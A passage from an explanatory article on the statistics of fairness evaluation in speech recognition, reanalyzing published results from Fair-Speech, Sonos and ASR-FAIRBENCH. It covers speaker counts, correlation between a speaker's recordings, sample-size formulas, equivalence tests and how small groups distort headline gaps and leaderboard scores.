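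Sekkat and colleagues found that white speakers had 1.59 times the odds of African American speakers of being understood exactly, with a p-value of 0.000055. That p-value corresponds to a difference of about four standard errors, but the 98 speakers made about 149 recordings each. If $\rho$, the correlation between recordings from the same speaker, were 0.1, the difference would be only about one standard error, which is too little to show a real difference between the groups. By the same calculation, the result stops being significant once $\rho$ is above 0.02. That value corresponds to a standard deviation of about five percentage points in how often speakers in the same group were understood, around the dataset's average of 89%.

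Speakers in the same group probably do differ by that much. Sekkat and colleagues plot each speaker's result and note that some are understood much less well than others in their group, perhaps because they hesitate, speak slowly or have a lisp. The regressions assume that this variation doesn't exist. An analysis of variance in the appendix found significant differences by age and region but not by gender or ethnicity. Its p-value for age was $10^{-15}$, compared with $10^{-80}$ in another test on the recordings. Sekkat and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy or say whether the analysis of variance used recordings or speakers, but using an average for each speaker would account for it.

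None of this shows that the system worked equally well for Black and white speakers. Earlier systems had large gaps between the two groups, and this one may have had one too. But 98 people are too few to establish a difference of that size, which is easy to miss when there are 14,626 recordings.

Herron and colleagues criticize the Sonos paper by name, arguing that utterances from one speaker are not independent, so a test that assumes independence isn't valid, however convenient. They make a similar complaint about two studies of Dutch speech recognition, which claimed significant results for groups with few speakers, probably by relying on the number of samples or hours. They are clearly right about the statistics. The best argument for the Sonos approach is that a simple method is easier for companies to adopt, but averaging each person's results and comparing the averages is even simpler.

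Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, found fewer significant differences in the Sonos data than Sekkat and colleagues had. Saha and colleagues tested two systems that write down speech sounds rather than words, and compared the groups' average error rates with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads. Error rates were similar for men and women. Speakers aged 42 to 54 had significantly lower error rates than those aged 17 to 28 and, on most measures, than children, but the other differences between age bands weren't significant. Sekkat and colleagues had found that every age band differed from the 17–28 band with a p-value below 0.0001. The two studies used different systems and error measures, so comparing them doesn't show how much the choice of statistical method matters.

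Which groups appear in the results can also depend on the number of utterances. Ginjala and colleagues report error rates for groups with at least 50 utterances. Fair-Speech speakers average about 45 each, so a first-language group can pass this threshold with two speakers.

### A puzzle in the Fair-Speech results

Veliche and colleagues used the mixed-effects Poisson model to analyze one of Meta's own systems on Fair-Speech. For income and first language, the model's results differ from the plain error rates in ways that their paper doesn't discuss. Each "plain" ratio below is the second group's published error rate divided by the first group's.

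| Comparison | Error rates | Plain ratio | Model's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, middle income | 4.95%, 4.54% | 0.92 | 1.20 (1.08 to 1.33) |
| Middle income, affluent | 4.54%, 3.07% | 0.68 | 0.72 (0.62 to 0.83) |
| Low income, affluent | 4.95%, 3.07% | 0.62 | 1.14 (0.88 to 1.48) |
| L1, L2 | 4.66%, 4.71% | 1.01 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.94) |

The plain error rate falls by 8% from the low to the middle income band, but in the model it rises by a statistically significant 20%. Veliche and colleagues list the difference as significant without mentioning that the model reverses its direction.

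A few speakers with very high error rates could explain why the pooled error rate falls from the low band to the middle band while the model's estimate rises. Suppose the low band has ten speakers who all say the same number of words. Nine have a 3% error rate and one has 22%, so their pooled rate is 4.9%. The middle band has ten speakers who all have a 4.5% error rate. The middle band's pooled rate is lower, although nine of the ten speakers in the low band have lower error rates than anyone in the middle band. The model works with logarithms and gives each speaker a personal level, so it attributes the 22% mostly to that one speaker. The typical error rate in the low band is then about 3.7%, and the ratio of the middle band to the low band is 4.5/3.7, or about 1.2.

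Some of the other evidence fits this explanation. Herron and colleagues ran other systems on Fair-Speech and found speakers with an average word error rate above 100%, so extreme speakers exist. The middle band has the worst plain error rate for the other three systems that Veliche and colleagues tested, and it is also the worst for eight of the nine systems in the 2026 comparison by Ginjala and colleagues. The 4.95% for this one system is the exception, and the system may have transcribed a handful of low-income speakers unusually badly. Outsiders can't check, because the system is internal to Meta and the paper gives no results for individual speakers.

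If this is what happened, neither ratio is wrong. The plain rates give the share of words that the system got wrong in each band, while the model compares typical speakers. A company that wants to know how many people have a very bad experience would learn little from the model's ratio, because the model assumes that the spread between speakers is the same in both groups and follows a bell curve. A low band with a few extreme speakers breaks that assumption. Liu, Veliche and Peng recommend checking the model's assumptions by examining the estimated personal levels, and publishing those levels would have explained why the ratios differ.

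The published ratio of 1.14 between the low and affluent bands was probably printed the wrong way round, with the low band divided by the affluent one. The error rate changes by a factor of 1.20 from low to middle and 0.72 from middle to affluent, so it should change by a factor of about 0.86 from low to affluent. The ratios for age and ethnicity multiply out in this way, and 1.14 is close to 1 divided by 0.86.

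## How many speakers does a group need?

The number of speakers a group needs depends on how small a gap the test should detect, how much error rates differ from person to person, and how much risk of a wrong answer the testers accept. Herron and colleagues combine these in a formula, and in their one worked example each group needs about 35 speakers. Fair-Speech and the Sonos test portion both have groups with fewer speakers than that.

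### Deriving the formula

The formula applies to two groups of equal size, compared by their per-speaker average error rates. It has five terms:

- $n$ is the number of speakers in each group.
- $\delta$ (delta) is the true gap that the test should be able to detect.
- $\sigma$ (sigma) is the standard deviation of speakers' error rates within a group, which measures between-speaker variation. The formula assumes that it is the same in both groups.
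- $z_\alpha$ controls false alarms. The test declares a gap when the observed difference is more than $z_\alpha$ standard errors from zero. With $z_\alpha = 1.96$, two groups with the same true error rate look different in 5% of tests.
- $z_\beta$ controls missed gaps. A value of 0.84 gives a statistical power of 80%, which means that the test detects a true gap of size $\delta$ four times out of five.

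The average of $n$ speakers has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all tests would observe a smaller difference and miss it. To reach 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

$$\delta = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

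Herron and colleagues assume a gap of 10 percentage points and a standard deviation of 15 points, which they consider reasonable based on their own tests on Fair-Speech. The formula then gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 10², or about 35 speakers per group.

Herron and colleagues describe this as a one-sided test, which looks for a gap in one direction only, such as whether a system is worse for L2 speakers. But a one-sided test at the 5% level uses $z_\alpha = 1.645$ and needs only about 28 speakers. The figure of 35 matches a two-sided test, which is the better choice for fairness because a gap can go in an unexpected direction. For example, three of the four systems that Veliche and colleagues tested on Fair-Speech made fewer errors on L2 speakers than on L1 speakers. Herron and colleagues also call $\sigma$ the variance, but the formula needs the standard deviation. Using the variance,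 0.0225, gives less than one speaker.

At 80% power, a test misses one in five gaps of the chosen size. Raising the power to 90% increases the number of speakers needed per group from 35 to 47. Comparing many groups also increases it. Fair-Speech's seven ethnic groups make 21 pairs, and if a system worked equally well for all seven, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about one false gap on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 21, which raises the number needed at 80% power from 35 to 68. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes a less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false findings among the gaps a study reports. That procedure would usually require between 35 and 68 speakers per group.

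### Small gaps need many more speakers

Halving the gap quadruples the number of speakers. The table gives the number needed in each group for a two-sided test with 80% power.

| True gap | Standard deviation 5 points | 10 points | 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 | 16 | 35 |
| 5 points | 16 | 63 | 141 |
| 2 points | 98 | 392 | 883 |
| 1 point | 392 | 1,570 | 3,532 |

A 10-point gap is very large for a system that makes five errors in every 100 words, and its developer would care about a gap of 2 points. At Herron and colleagues' standard deviation, detecting a gap that small would take more speakers in each group than Fair-Speech has in total. If the standard deviation were 5 points, about 100 speakers per group would be enough.

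The 15-point standard deviation comes from tests of older models. A more accurate system should have a smaller one, but its gaps between groups will probably be smaller too. If a new version halves everyone's error rate, a 10-point gap becomes 5 points, the standard deviation falls to 7.5, and the formula still gives 35 speakers. A small test set may therefore still be inadequate for a better system.

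The formula needs a value for $\sigma$, but many papers publish only averages. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) recommends reporting the median and standard deviation of error rates. Planning a test requires the standard deviation across speakers, because the standard deviation across utterances is usually larger and measures something else.

A standard deviation estimated from a small pilot can be far off. If error rates follow a bell curve and the estimate comes from 17 speakers, the true need could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 speakers when the calculation gives 35. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give an extreme example using training runs of a model, to which the same statistics apply. When they estimated the variation from only two runs of each of two methods, the number of runs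 they needed could have been anywhere from 4 to 3,542. They suggest planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variation instead of the best guess. They also found their formula unreliable below five units per group, so the 4 in the table's top row is not a recommendation to recruit four people.

The gap in the formula should be the smallest one that matters, chosen before the test. Herron and colleagues instead use the observed gap when they apply the formula to decide which of Fair-Speech's combined groups have enough speakers to report. A group that happens to contain a few people with very high error rates then appears to need fewer speakers. They acknowledge that this makes wrong conclusions about extreme groups more likely. The check also adds no information beyond the p-value, because an observed gap passes only when it exceeds about 2.8 standard errors, which is equivalent to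 a p-value below about 0.005. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, notes that comparing an effect with the smallest detectable one after testing it only restates its p-value.

### When one group is much larger

For groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ speakers, the smallest gap that a test can detect with the chosen power is

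$$\delta_{\min} = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

The results below use the published Fair-Speech counts and two possible standard deviations.

| Fair-Speech comparison | Speakers | Smallest detectable gap, standard deviation 15 points | Standard deviation 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern or North African, white | 17, 124 | 10.9 points | 3.6 points |
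| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander, white | 22, 124 | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| Income above $100,000, up to $50,000 | 41, 335 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Hispanic, white | 63, 124 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Black, white | 180, 124 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Women, men | 321, 272 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

Even with unlimited white speakers, the smallest detectable gap in the first row would fall only from 10.9 points to 10.2.

Gaps well below these limits can still matter. Whisper large-v2, an older model, had a word error rate of 5.08% for the Middle Eastern or North African speakers and 3.96% for the white speakers. If that 1.1-point gap held for the two populations, Middle Eastern or North African speakers would get 28% more errors than white speakers. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 2,800 speakers per group at a standard deviation of 15 points, or about 310 at 5 points.

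Sekkat and colleagues set their minimum number of speakers for each combined group in Sonos partly to give their statistical tests enough power, but they don't say how large a gap they wanted to detect. An equal split would have put about 13 speakers in each group. Comparing two groups of that size can reveal only a gap larger than the standard deviation, about 16 points if the standard deviation is 15 points.

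### More speakers or more recordings each

Suppose a team can collect 748 recordings from a small group. It could record 17 people 44 times each, much as in Fair-Speech, or 68 people 11 times each. The table compares four ways to divide the recordings. It assumes that the comparison group has the same numbers of speakers and recordings, that speakers' measured error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points when each person makes 44 recordings, and that $\rho$, the share of the variation that comes from differences between speakers, is 0.1.

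| Speakers | Recordings each | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44 | 14.4 points |
| 34 | 22 | 11.0 points |
| 68 | 11 | 8.9 points |
| 187 | 4 | 7.1 points |

With 11 recordings per person, each person's error rate is less precise, and the standard deviation of these rates rises from 15 points to about 18. Averaging over four times as many people more than makes up for this. If the team instead kept the 17 speakers and made unlimited recordings of each, the smallest detectable gap would fall only to about 13 points.

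Medical trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment have the same limit. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clinics on each side may be unable to reach 80% power even with infinitely many patients per clinic. For an effect of half a standard deviation, this happens when differences between clinics account for more than 7.9% of the variation.

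Scores for a group with few speakers are also less stable when only the choice of recordings changes. *Design Guidelines for Inclusive Speaker Verification Evaluation Datasets* (2022) covers software that checks whether two recordings come from the same person. The researchers built five random versions of each test set and found that scores varied most for Indian speakers and least for UK speakers. Scores generally varied more for groups with fewer people.

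Recruiting an extra person costs more than asking someone already recruited for another recording, so the best design isn't one recording each. If recruiting a speaker costs $c$ and each recording costs $k$, the most precise result for a fixed budget comes from

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{k}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

recordings per speaker. With $\rho$ at 0.1, 44 recordings each is the best choice only if recruiting someone costs as much as about 215 recordings. At 30 cents a recording, the rate that the Speech Accessibility Project offered in 2024, that is about $65. This is plausible for a group that is hard to find, such as Asian women over 55. The 163 recordings per Asian speaker in the Sonos test portion would make sense only if recruiting each person cost as much as nearly 3,000 recordings.

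### Reading the Fair-Speech intervals

The published confidence intervals below show how much the number of speakers matters in practice. They come from Veliche and colleagues' mixed-effects model of Meta's own system. Each ratio is the first group's error rate divided by the second's.

| Comparison | Speakers | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / Middle Eastern or North African | 124, 17 | 0.88 | 0.61 to 1.25 |
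| White / Black | 124, 180 | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.57 |
| Middle Eastern or North African / Black | 17, 180 | 0.59 | 0.49 to 0.70 |

In the first row, the best estimate is that white speakers have 12% fewer errors than Middle Eastern or North African speakers. The interval runs from 39% fewer to 25% more, so the data don't show which group the system serves better.

The second row is far more precise. White speakers have between 43% and 55% fewer errors than Black speakers, but this interval covers only uncertainty about which people were sampled. The system's plain error rates were 4.03% for White speakers and 4.90% for Black speakers, a difference of only 18%. As with income, the model's ratio for typical speakers can be far from the ratio of the plain error rates, even when its interval is narrow.

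The third interval is oddly narrow. Changing the comparison group doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 17 people. The interval for the white and Black groups is narrow, so neither group adds much uncertainty, and nearly all the width of the first interval must come from the 17 people. The third interval should then run from about 0.42 to 0.83, but the published one is little more than half as wide.

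Veliche and colleagues don't explain why the interval for the 17 speakers, 0.49 to 0.70, is so narrow. They may have fitted a separate model to each pair of groups, which would estimate one spread for all the speakers in the pair, and 180 of these 197 speakers are Black. If error rates vary less, relative to their average, among Black speakers than among the other 17, the model would underestimate the variation among the 17. The interval for the 22 Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander speakers against Black speakers, 0.54 to 0.73, is also narrow. The wider interval would still exclude 1, so the finding that the system does worse for Black speakers still holds. But 0.49 to 0.70 isn't a reliable guide to how precise a result from 17 speakers can be.

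### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

A test can fail to find a gap because the groups are equal or because it has too few speakers. Researchers often ignore the second possibility. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

Under a common definition of fairness in speech recognition, as Herron and colleagues set it out, a system is fair to a group if the group's difference from the average is statistically negligible. This treats a failure to detect a difference as evidence that there is none, so a company could make its system count as fair by testing it on fewer people. Herron and colleagues are careful about small groups elsewhere, but they also conclude from non-significant results that gender, age and income have no broad effect on error rates in Fair-Speech.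 Their comparisons matched speakers on every other label, which left very few people on each side, so the tests may have missed real gaps.

No amount of data can show that a gap is exactly zero. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, traces the usual solution to Hodges and Lehmann, who suggested in 1954 that researchers test whether a difference is smaller than the smallest one of practical interest. Researchers now usually do this with two one-sided tests. For speech recognition, the steps would be:

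1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, such as 2 points in either direction.
2. Test whether the data rule out a gap of 2 points or more in one group's favour.
3. Test whether they rule out a gap of 2 points or more in the other's favour.
4. Call the groups equivalent only if both tests succeed.

Running both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Lakens gives the number of speakers needed if the true gap is zero. With $\Delta$ for the margin, it is

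$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_{\beta/2})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 because each test is one-sided. The chance of missing equivalence is split between the two tests, so $z_{\beta/2}$ is 1.28 at 80% power. For a 2-point margin, the formula gives about 960 speakers per group at a standard deviation of 15 points and 107 at 5 points, slightly more than are needed to detect a 2-point gap. If the true gap is 1 point rather than zero, the number needed at a standard deviation of 5 points rises from 107 to about 310.

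Applying this to Fair-Speech shows the difference between a non-significant result and evidence of equal error rates. Suppose a regulator accepted any ratio of error rates between 0.80 and 1.25. The 90% intervals here come from the published 95% ones.

| Comparison | Ratio | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.56 | A gap, larger than the margin |
| Aged 46–65 / 31–45 | 0.91 | 0.82 to 1.01 | Equivalent within the margin |
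| White / Middle Eastern or North African | 0.88 | 0.65 to 1.19 | Undecided |

The last two comparisons are both non-significant and have almost the same ratio, but only the one between age bands, with 414 speakers, supports a claim that the system treats the groups about equally. Judging by the width of the published interval, a test would need roughly 170 speakers in each of the white and Middle Eastern or North African groups to have an 80% chance of showing that the system treats them about equally, if it really does. A fourth possible outcome is that a very large test set could find a significant gap of 3%, which is real but well inside the margin.

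Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have enough data to detect. That would be a bad rule for fairness tests, because a set with 17 speakers would get a margin of more than 10 points, and a badly biased system could pass. Knopov and Shvai treat the margin as a judgement about practical consequences, whatever the data can detect, which makes more sense when the errors harm users.

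Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used such a test to audit language models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They asked five models to rank applications that were the same on average but carried names associated with different ethnic groups. An earlier study had found a penalty of 0.067 rank positions for one group, so they took that as their margin. For hiring, they collected extra rankings until they could rule out a penalty that large. For lending and medical triage, the smallest penalties they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they reported that a penalty of 0.067 was "neither detected nor excluded".

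Requiring equivalence also means that a company no longer benefits from a small test set. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes equivalence tests for insurance prices because they require the firm to prove that it complies, rather than the regulator to prove that it doesn't. A company that records 17 people from a group will probably pass an ordinary significance test, but it will almost certainly fail an equivalence test with a sensible margin until it recruits more.

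## How can a small group distort the headline gap or a leaderboard score?

A test on Fair-Speech gives 18 error rates for each system. Papers usually reduce the rates under each demographic label to the gap between the best and worst groups, a measure that *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes as widely adopted. The gap depends on only two groups, so if one is small, a headline result from a dataset of 593 people can depend on the error rate of a few dozen.

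Papers also calculate the gap in different ways. Veliche and colleagues divide the difference between the highest and lowest error rates by the highest, Liu and colleagues divide it by the lowest, and Ginjala and colleagues divide the highest rate by the lowest. For example, Meta trained a semi-supervised system on over 2 million hours of social media videos. Its WERs on Fair-Speech, published in 2024 and now old, range from 3.07% for the affluent income band to 4.95% for the low band. The difference of 1.88 points is a gap of 38% by the first method and 61% by the second, and the third gives a ratio of 1.61. Percentage gaps from Fair-Speech and Casual Conversations therefore can't be compared without converting one of them.

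### The gap is above zero even when all groups are equal

If a system works equally well for seven groups, their measured error rates will still differ, because each group's speakers are a sample and some samples are easier to transcribe than others. The gap between the highest and lowest measured rates can't be negative, so its average across repeated samples is above zero even though the true gap is zero.

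Factory engineers use the range of small samples to monitor production, so there are tables of its expected size. The values below come from the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*. They apply when the groups' rates are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same standard error.

| Groups compared | Example | Expected gap with no true difference |
|---|---|---|
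| 2 | Women and men | 1.13 standard errors |
| 3 | Fair-Speech income bands | 1.69 |
| 4 | Fair-Speech age bands | 2.06 |
| 6 | Skin types in Casual Conversations | 2.53 |
| 7 | Fair-Speech ethnic groups | 2.70 |

For two groups, the difference between their rates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ standard errors. The average absolute value of a normally distributed variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so the average gap is $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.13, standard errors.

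A label with more groups tends to show a larger gap, even if the system is no less fair. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) demonstrated this in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* by dividing 5,000 simulated people into equal groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150. All six summary measures they tried, including the difference and the ratio between the best and worst groups, overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A developer could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands.

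Small groups increase the gap that chance alone would produce. If Fair-Speech's 593 speakers were spread evenly over the seven ethnic groups, and speakers' error rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected gap with no true difference between groups would be about 1.5 points. With the actual group sizes, which range from 17 to 180 speakers, it rises to about 2.0 points. The semi-supervised system's published gap between ethnic groups is 1.58 points, so chance could easily produce one that large.

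A confidence interval built by ordinary resampling doesn't correct the upward bias in a measure of the gap between groups. Resampling adds a second layer of random variation to each group's rate, which pushes the measure up further. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance and calculated the variance between groups. In 1,000 runs, the usual 95% interval never contained the true variance, zero.

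Their correction subtracts the variation that chance would produce. For $K$ groups with measured rates $Y_k$, average $\bar{Y}$ and estimated standard errors $\hat{\sigma}_k$, it is

$$\text{corrected variance} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k - \bar{Y})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat{\sigma}_k^2$$

A negative corrected variance is set to zero, and intervals need a second correction for the resampling. For the semi-supervised system's seven ethnic groups, the first term is 0.35. If the standard deviation between speakers is 5 points, the second term is 0.56, so the corrected variance is zero. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the second term is 0.20 and some variation remains. Neither result shows whether a particular pair of groups differs, and one pair in these data does differ clearly.

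### The 38% and 31% gaps in Fair-Speech

Recalculating Veliche and colleagues' gaps without the smallest groups gives very different figures for the semi-supervised system.

| Label | Published gap | Worst group | Best group | Gap without the smallest groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 38% | Up to $50,000 (335 speakers), 4.95% | Above $100,000 (41 speakers), 3.07% | 8% |
| Ethnicity | 31% | Hispanic (63 speakers), 5.09% | Pacific Islander (22 speakers), 3.51% | 21% |

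The income figure leaves out the 41 affluent speakers, and the ethnicity figure leaves out the two groups with fewer than 25 speakers.

The affluent band also affects a conclusion about training data. Veliche and colleagues found that the semi-supervised system had lower error rates than a smaller one trained only on human-transcribed videos, but a wider income gap (38% instead of 31%). Without the affluent band, the semi-supervised system has the narrower gap (8% instead of 14%).

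This doesn't show that the true income gap is 8%. The affluent speakers had the lowest error rate with all four systems Veliche and colleagues tested and all nine Ginjala and colleagues tested. People with high incomes may well have better phones and quieter homes. But all 13 results come from the same 41 people, who may not be typical.

Neither headline pair differed significantly in Veliche and colleagues' mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between speakers. The interval for the low and affluent bands was 0.88 to 1.48. The order of the ethnic groups was reversed, with a typical Pacific Islander speaker having 19% more errors than a typical Hispanic speaker (interval from 12% fewer to 59% more). The largest difference in the model was significant, but it was between Black and white speakers, and the 31% figure involves neither group.

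The other three systems on Fair-Speech don't have this problem. Their worst group is always the 180 Black speakers, and their best is either the 124 white speakers or the 82 Asian speakers, so removing the two smallest groups leaves their gaps unchanged. Whisper large-v2, for example, had a WER of 9.52% for Black speakers and 3.70% for Asian speakers, a gap of 61%. A quick check of how many speakers are in the best and worst groups catches the most serious distortions.

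### Which groups count in Casual Conversations

Type I is the smallest skin-type group in Casual Conversations, with 22 of the 573 hours. It had the lowest WER with all four systems that Liu and colleagues tested in 2021, so every published gap between skin types is measured from this group.

| System | Published gap | Gap without type I |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on audiobooks | 37% | 21% |
| Trained on transcribed videos | 34% | 15% |
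| Semi-supervised | 33% | 12% |
| Larger semi-supervised model | 30% | 8% |

Here the small group's result may reflect a real pattern, because type I probably has over a hundred speakers, and type II, with 160 hours, had the second-lowest WER every time. But most of the headline gap depends on the group with the least data.

Liu and colleagues treated gender differently, leaving the "other" group out of the gap. Including it would have raised the most accurate system's gap from 33% to 188%, based on 0.2 hours of speech, about as much as one average participant supplied. Leaving the group out was sensible, but they state no minimum size, so readers can't tell how much speech, between 0.2 and 22 hours, they would have required to include a group.

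Ginjala and colleagues state a minimum of 50 utterances per group, but a group can meet it with only two speakers. With Whisper-small, an older model, they found that the highest error rate for any first language (French, 14.3%) was 15 times the lowest (Filipino, 1.0%). Filipino is a standardised form of Tagalog, which they list separately, at 3.3%. Without the Filipino group, the lowest rate would be 2.5%, for Nepali, and the ratio would fall to 5.7.

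They take the ratio as evidence that Whisper is unusually sensitive to first language, and write that the ratio is at most 5.38 for newer systems built on large language models. But in their table, one of those newer systems, Granite-Speech-2B, has a ratio of 10.48 because its error rate for Russian speakers is 22.4%. The larger version has an error rate of 8.6% for those speakers and an overall ratio of 3.51. A few bad transcripts in a tiny group could explain the difference.

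### Testing 21 pairs of groups

Veliche and colleagues report an interval for each of the 21 pairs of ethnic groups in Fair-Speech. Nine of them exclude 1, the value for no difference, but the intervals aren't corrected for the number of comparisons.

The main finding holds after correction for multiple comparisons. Based on the p-values implied by the published intervals, seven of the nine pairs remain significant under the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 21. The other two pairs compare Native American speakers with Asian and Hispanic speakers. All nine remain significant under the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Black speakers differ significantly from every other group under both.

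Making fewer comparisons also helps. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group of patients with all other patients, then applies the Bonferroni correction. For seven groups that means seven tests, with a threshold of 0.7% instead of 0.24%. But a group could match the pooled result for everyone else while doing much worse than the best-served group.

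With seven groups, testing only the best against the worst doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing them involves comparing all 21 pairs. If the groups are the same size and have the same true error rate, an ordinary 5% test of the highest observed error rate against the lowest will show a significant gap about 44% of the time.

### ASR-FAIRBENCH

A small group's influence can be harder to see in a leaderboard score than in a headline gap, because calculating the score takes several more steps. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) presents a public leaderboard that uses Fair-Speech to rank speech recognition systems on accuracy and fairness together.

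To save computing time, it tests each system on a 10% sample of 2,648 utterances. The smallest ethnic group, with 749 utterances in the full dataset, has about 75 in the sample. Rai and colleagues defend the sample by comparing its entropy with that of the full dataset:

$$H = -\sum_g q_g \log_2 q_g$$

$q_g$ is group $g$'s share of the utterances. The entropy for ethnicity is 2.50 in both. But the formula uses only shares, so a sample of 100 utterances with the same mix would also score 2.50, with only about three utterances from Middle Eastern or North African speakers. Entropy can show that a sample has the right proportions, but not that it is large enough.

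The 90% cut may remove less than 90% of the information. If the 75 utterances still come from all 17 people, and the correlation between one person's utterances is 0.1, they carry as much information as about 56 independent utterances, compared with 141 for the full 749. First language is a bigger concern. Its entropy is 1.40, above the maximum of 1 for two groups, so Rai and colleagues must have counted individual languages. A language with one speaker would have only four or five utterances in the sample.

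The score has five steps:

1. A mixed-effects Poisson model predicts a WER for each group.
2. Under each label, the worst group gets 0 and the best gets 100. The others fall in between, in proportion to their WER.
3. The label's score is the average of its groups' scores, weighted by each group's share.
4. If the differences under a label are significant, with a p-value $p$ below 0.05, the label's score is multiplied by $p/0.05$.
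5. The average over all labels is the overall fairness score. The final result, the Fairness-Adjusted ASR Score, is $10 \times \log_{10}(\text{fairness}/\text{WER})$.

The second step discards the size of the gap. Suppose that L1 speakers supply 80% of the recordings and L2 speakers 20%:

| System | L1 WER | L2 WER | Score before step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 5.1% | 80 |
| B | 5.0% | 20.0% | 80 |
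| C | 5.1% | 5.0% | 20 |

Systems A and B get the same score, even though A is almost perfectly fair and B performs very poorly for L2 speakers. System C is as fair as A but scores 60 points lower, because it performs slightly better for the smaller group than for the larger one.

The fourth step should separate A from B, but it uses a p-value, which depends on the amount of data as well as on the gap. Suppose a test of 100 speakers measures a gap of 1.5 standard errors, and larger tests find the same gap.

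| Speakers | p-value | Score after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 80 |
| 200 | 0.034 | 54 |
| 400 | 0.0027 | 4 |

If this were the only label and the WER were 5%, the final score would fall from 32.0 to 19.4. That drop is larger than the difference between the first and last of the five systems on the published leaderboard, which scored 29.41 and 19.82. The 10% sample probably raises scores, because a system looks fairer when the test has too few speakers to detect its gaps.

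A small group can also change other groups' scores. Applying steps 2 and 3 to the semi-supervised system's published income results gives a score of 15, but without the 41 affluent speakers it would be 40. When they are included, the affluent band scores 100 and the middle band drops from 100 to 22, although the system performs equally well on the middle band in both cases. For ethnicity, the score is 43 with all seven groups and 58 without the two smallest.

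With four or five equally weighted labels, a change of 25 points in one of them moves the overall fairness score by 5 or 6, which can reorder the leaderboard. Wav2Vec2-large ranks above HuBERT-large despite a higher WER (0.43 against 0.40) because its fairness score is 5.6 points higher. Rai and colleagues cite this pair as evidence that fairness can outweigh a small advantage in accuracy, but the difference in fairness could equally come from which small group happened to be best. They also describe Whisper-tiny as fairer than Whisper-medium, with scores of 65 and 57, but the higher score doesn't show that its gaps are smaller.

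### The case for a single score

Rai and colleagues built the leaderboard because existing ones ranked systems only on overall accuracy, and a system tuned for that can do badly for speakers with less common accents. Anyone can submit a model and receive an audit within minutes, which would be harder with the full dataset. Developers pay attention to rankings, so including fairness in the score might get them to test for it.

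Lum and colleagues criticise the usual summary figures but still want summary figures of some kind, because a team may have to choose among hundreds or thousands of candidate models, and nobody can study a bar chart of every group for each. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* adds that an explicit measure makes studies easier to compare. It also warns that combined scores contain value judgements, and asks researchers to be open about the choices behind them.

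These are good reasons for a single score, but not for the way ASR-FAIRBENCH calculates it. A simpler formula appears in *Normal-Anchored First-Order Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning based Whisper Fine-Tuning for Enhancing Fairness* (2026), a study of people with cleft lip and palate:

$$\text{fairness score} = -\alpha \times \text{average WER} - \beta \times \text{gap}$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ explicitly set how much accuracy counts relative to fairness. With both set to 1, systems A and C above score −5.15 and system B scores −27.5, which is the right order. The number of speakers no longer enters the formula directly, although the gap is still biased upwards when groups are small.

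Any single gap figure also needs each group's error rate beside it. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests, Wav2Vec2-large had the smallest ratio between ethnic groups, 1.58, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a ratio of 3.03 but the lowest WER for Black speakers of the nine systems, 8.5%. A leaderboard could still sort by one column and show, next to each gap, the two groups that produced it, with their error rates and numbers of speakers.

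## Is a gap due to the group, or to who happens to be in it?

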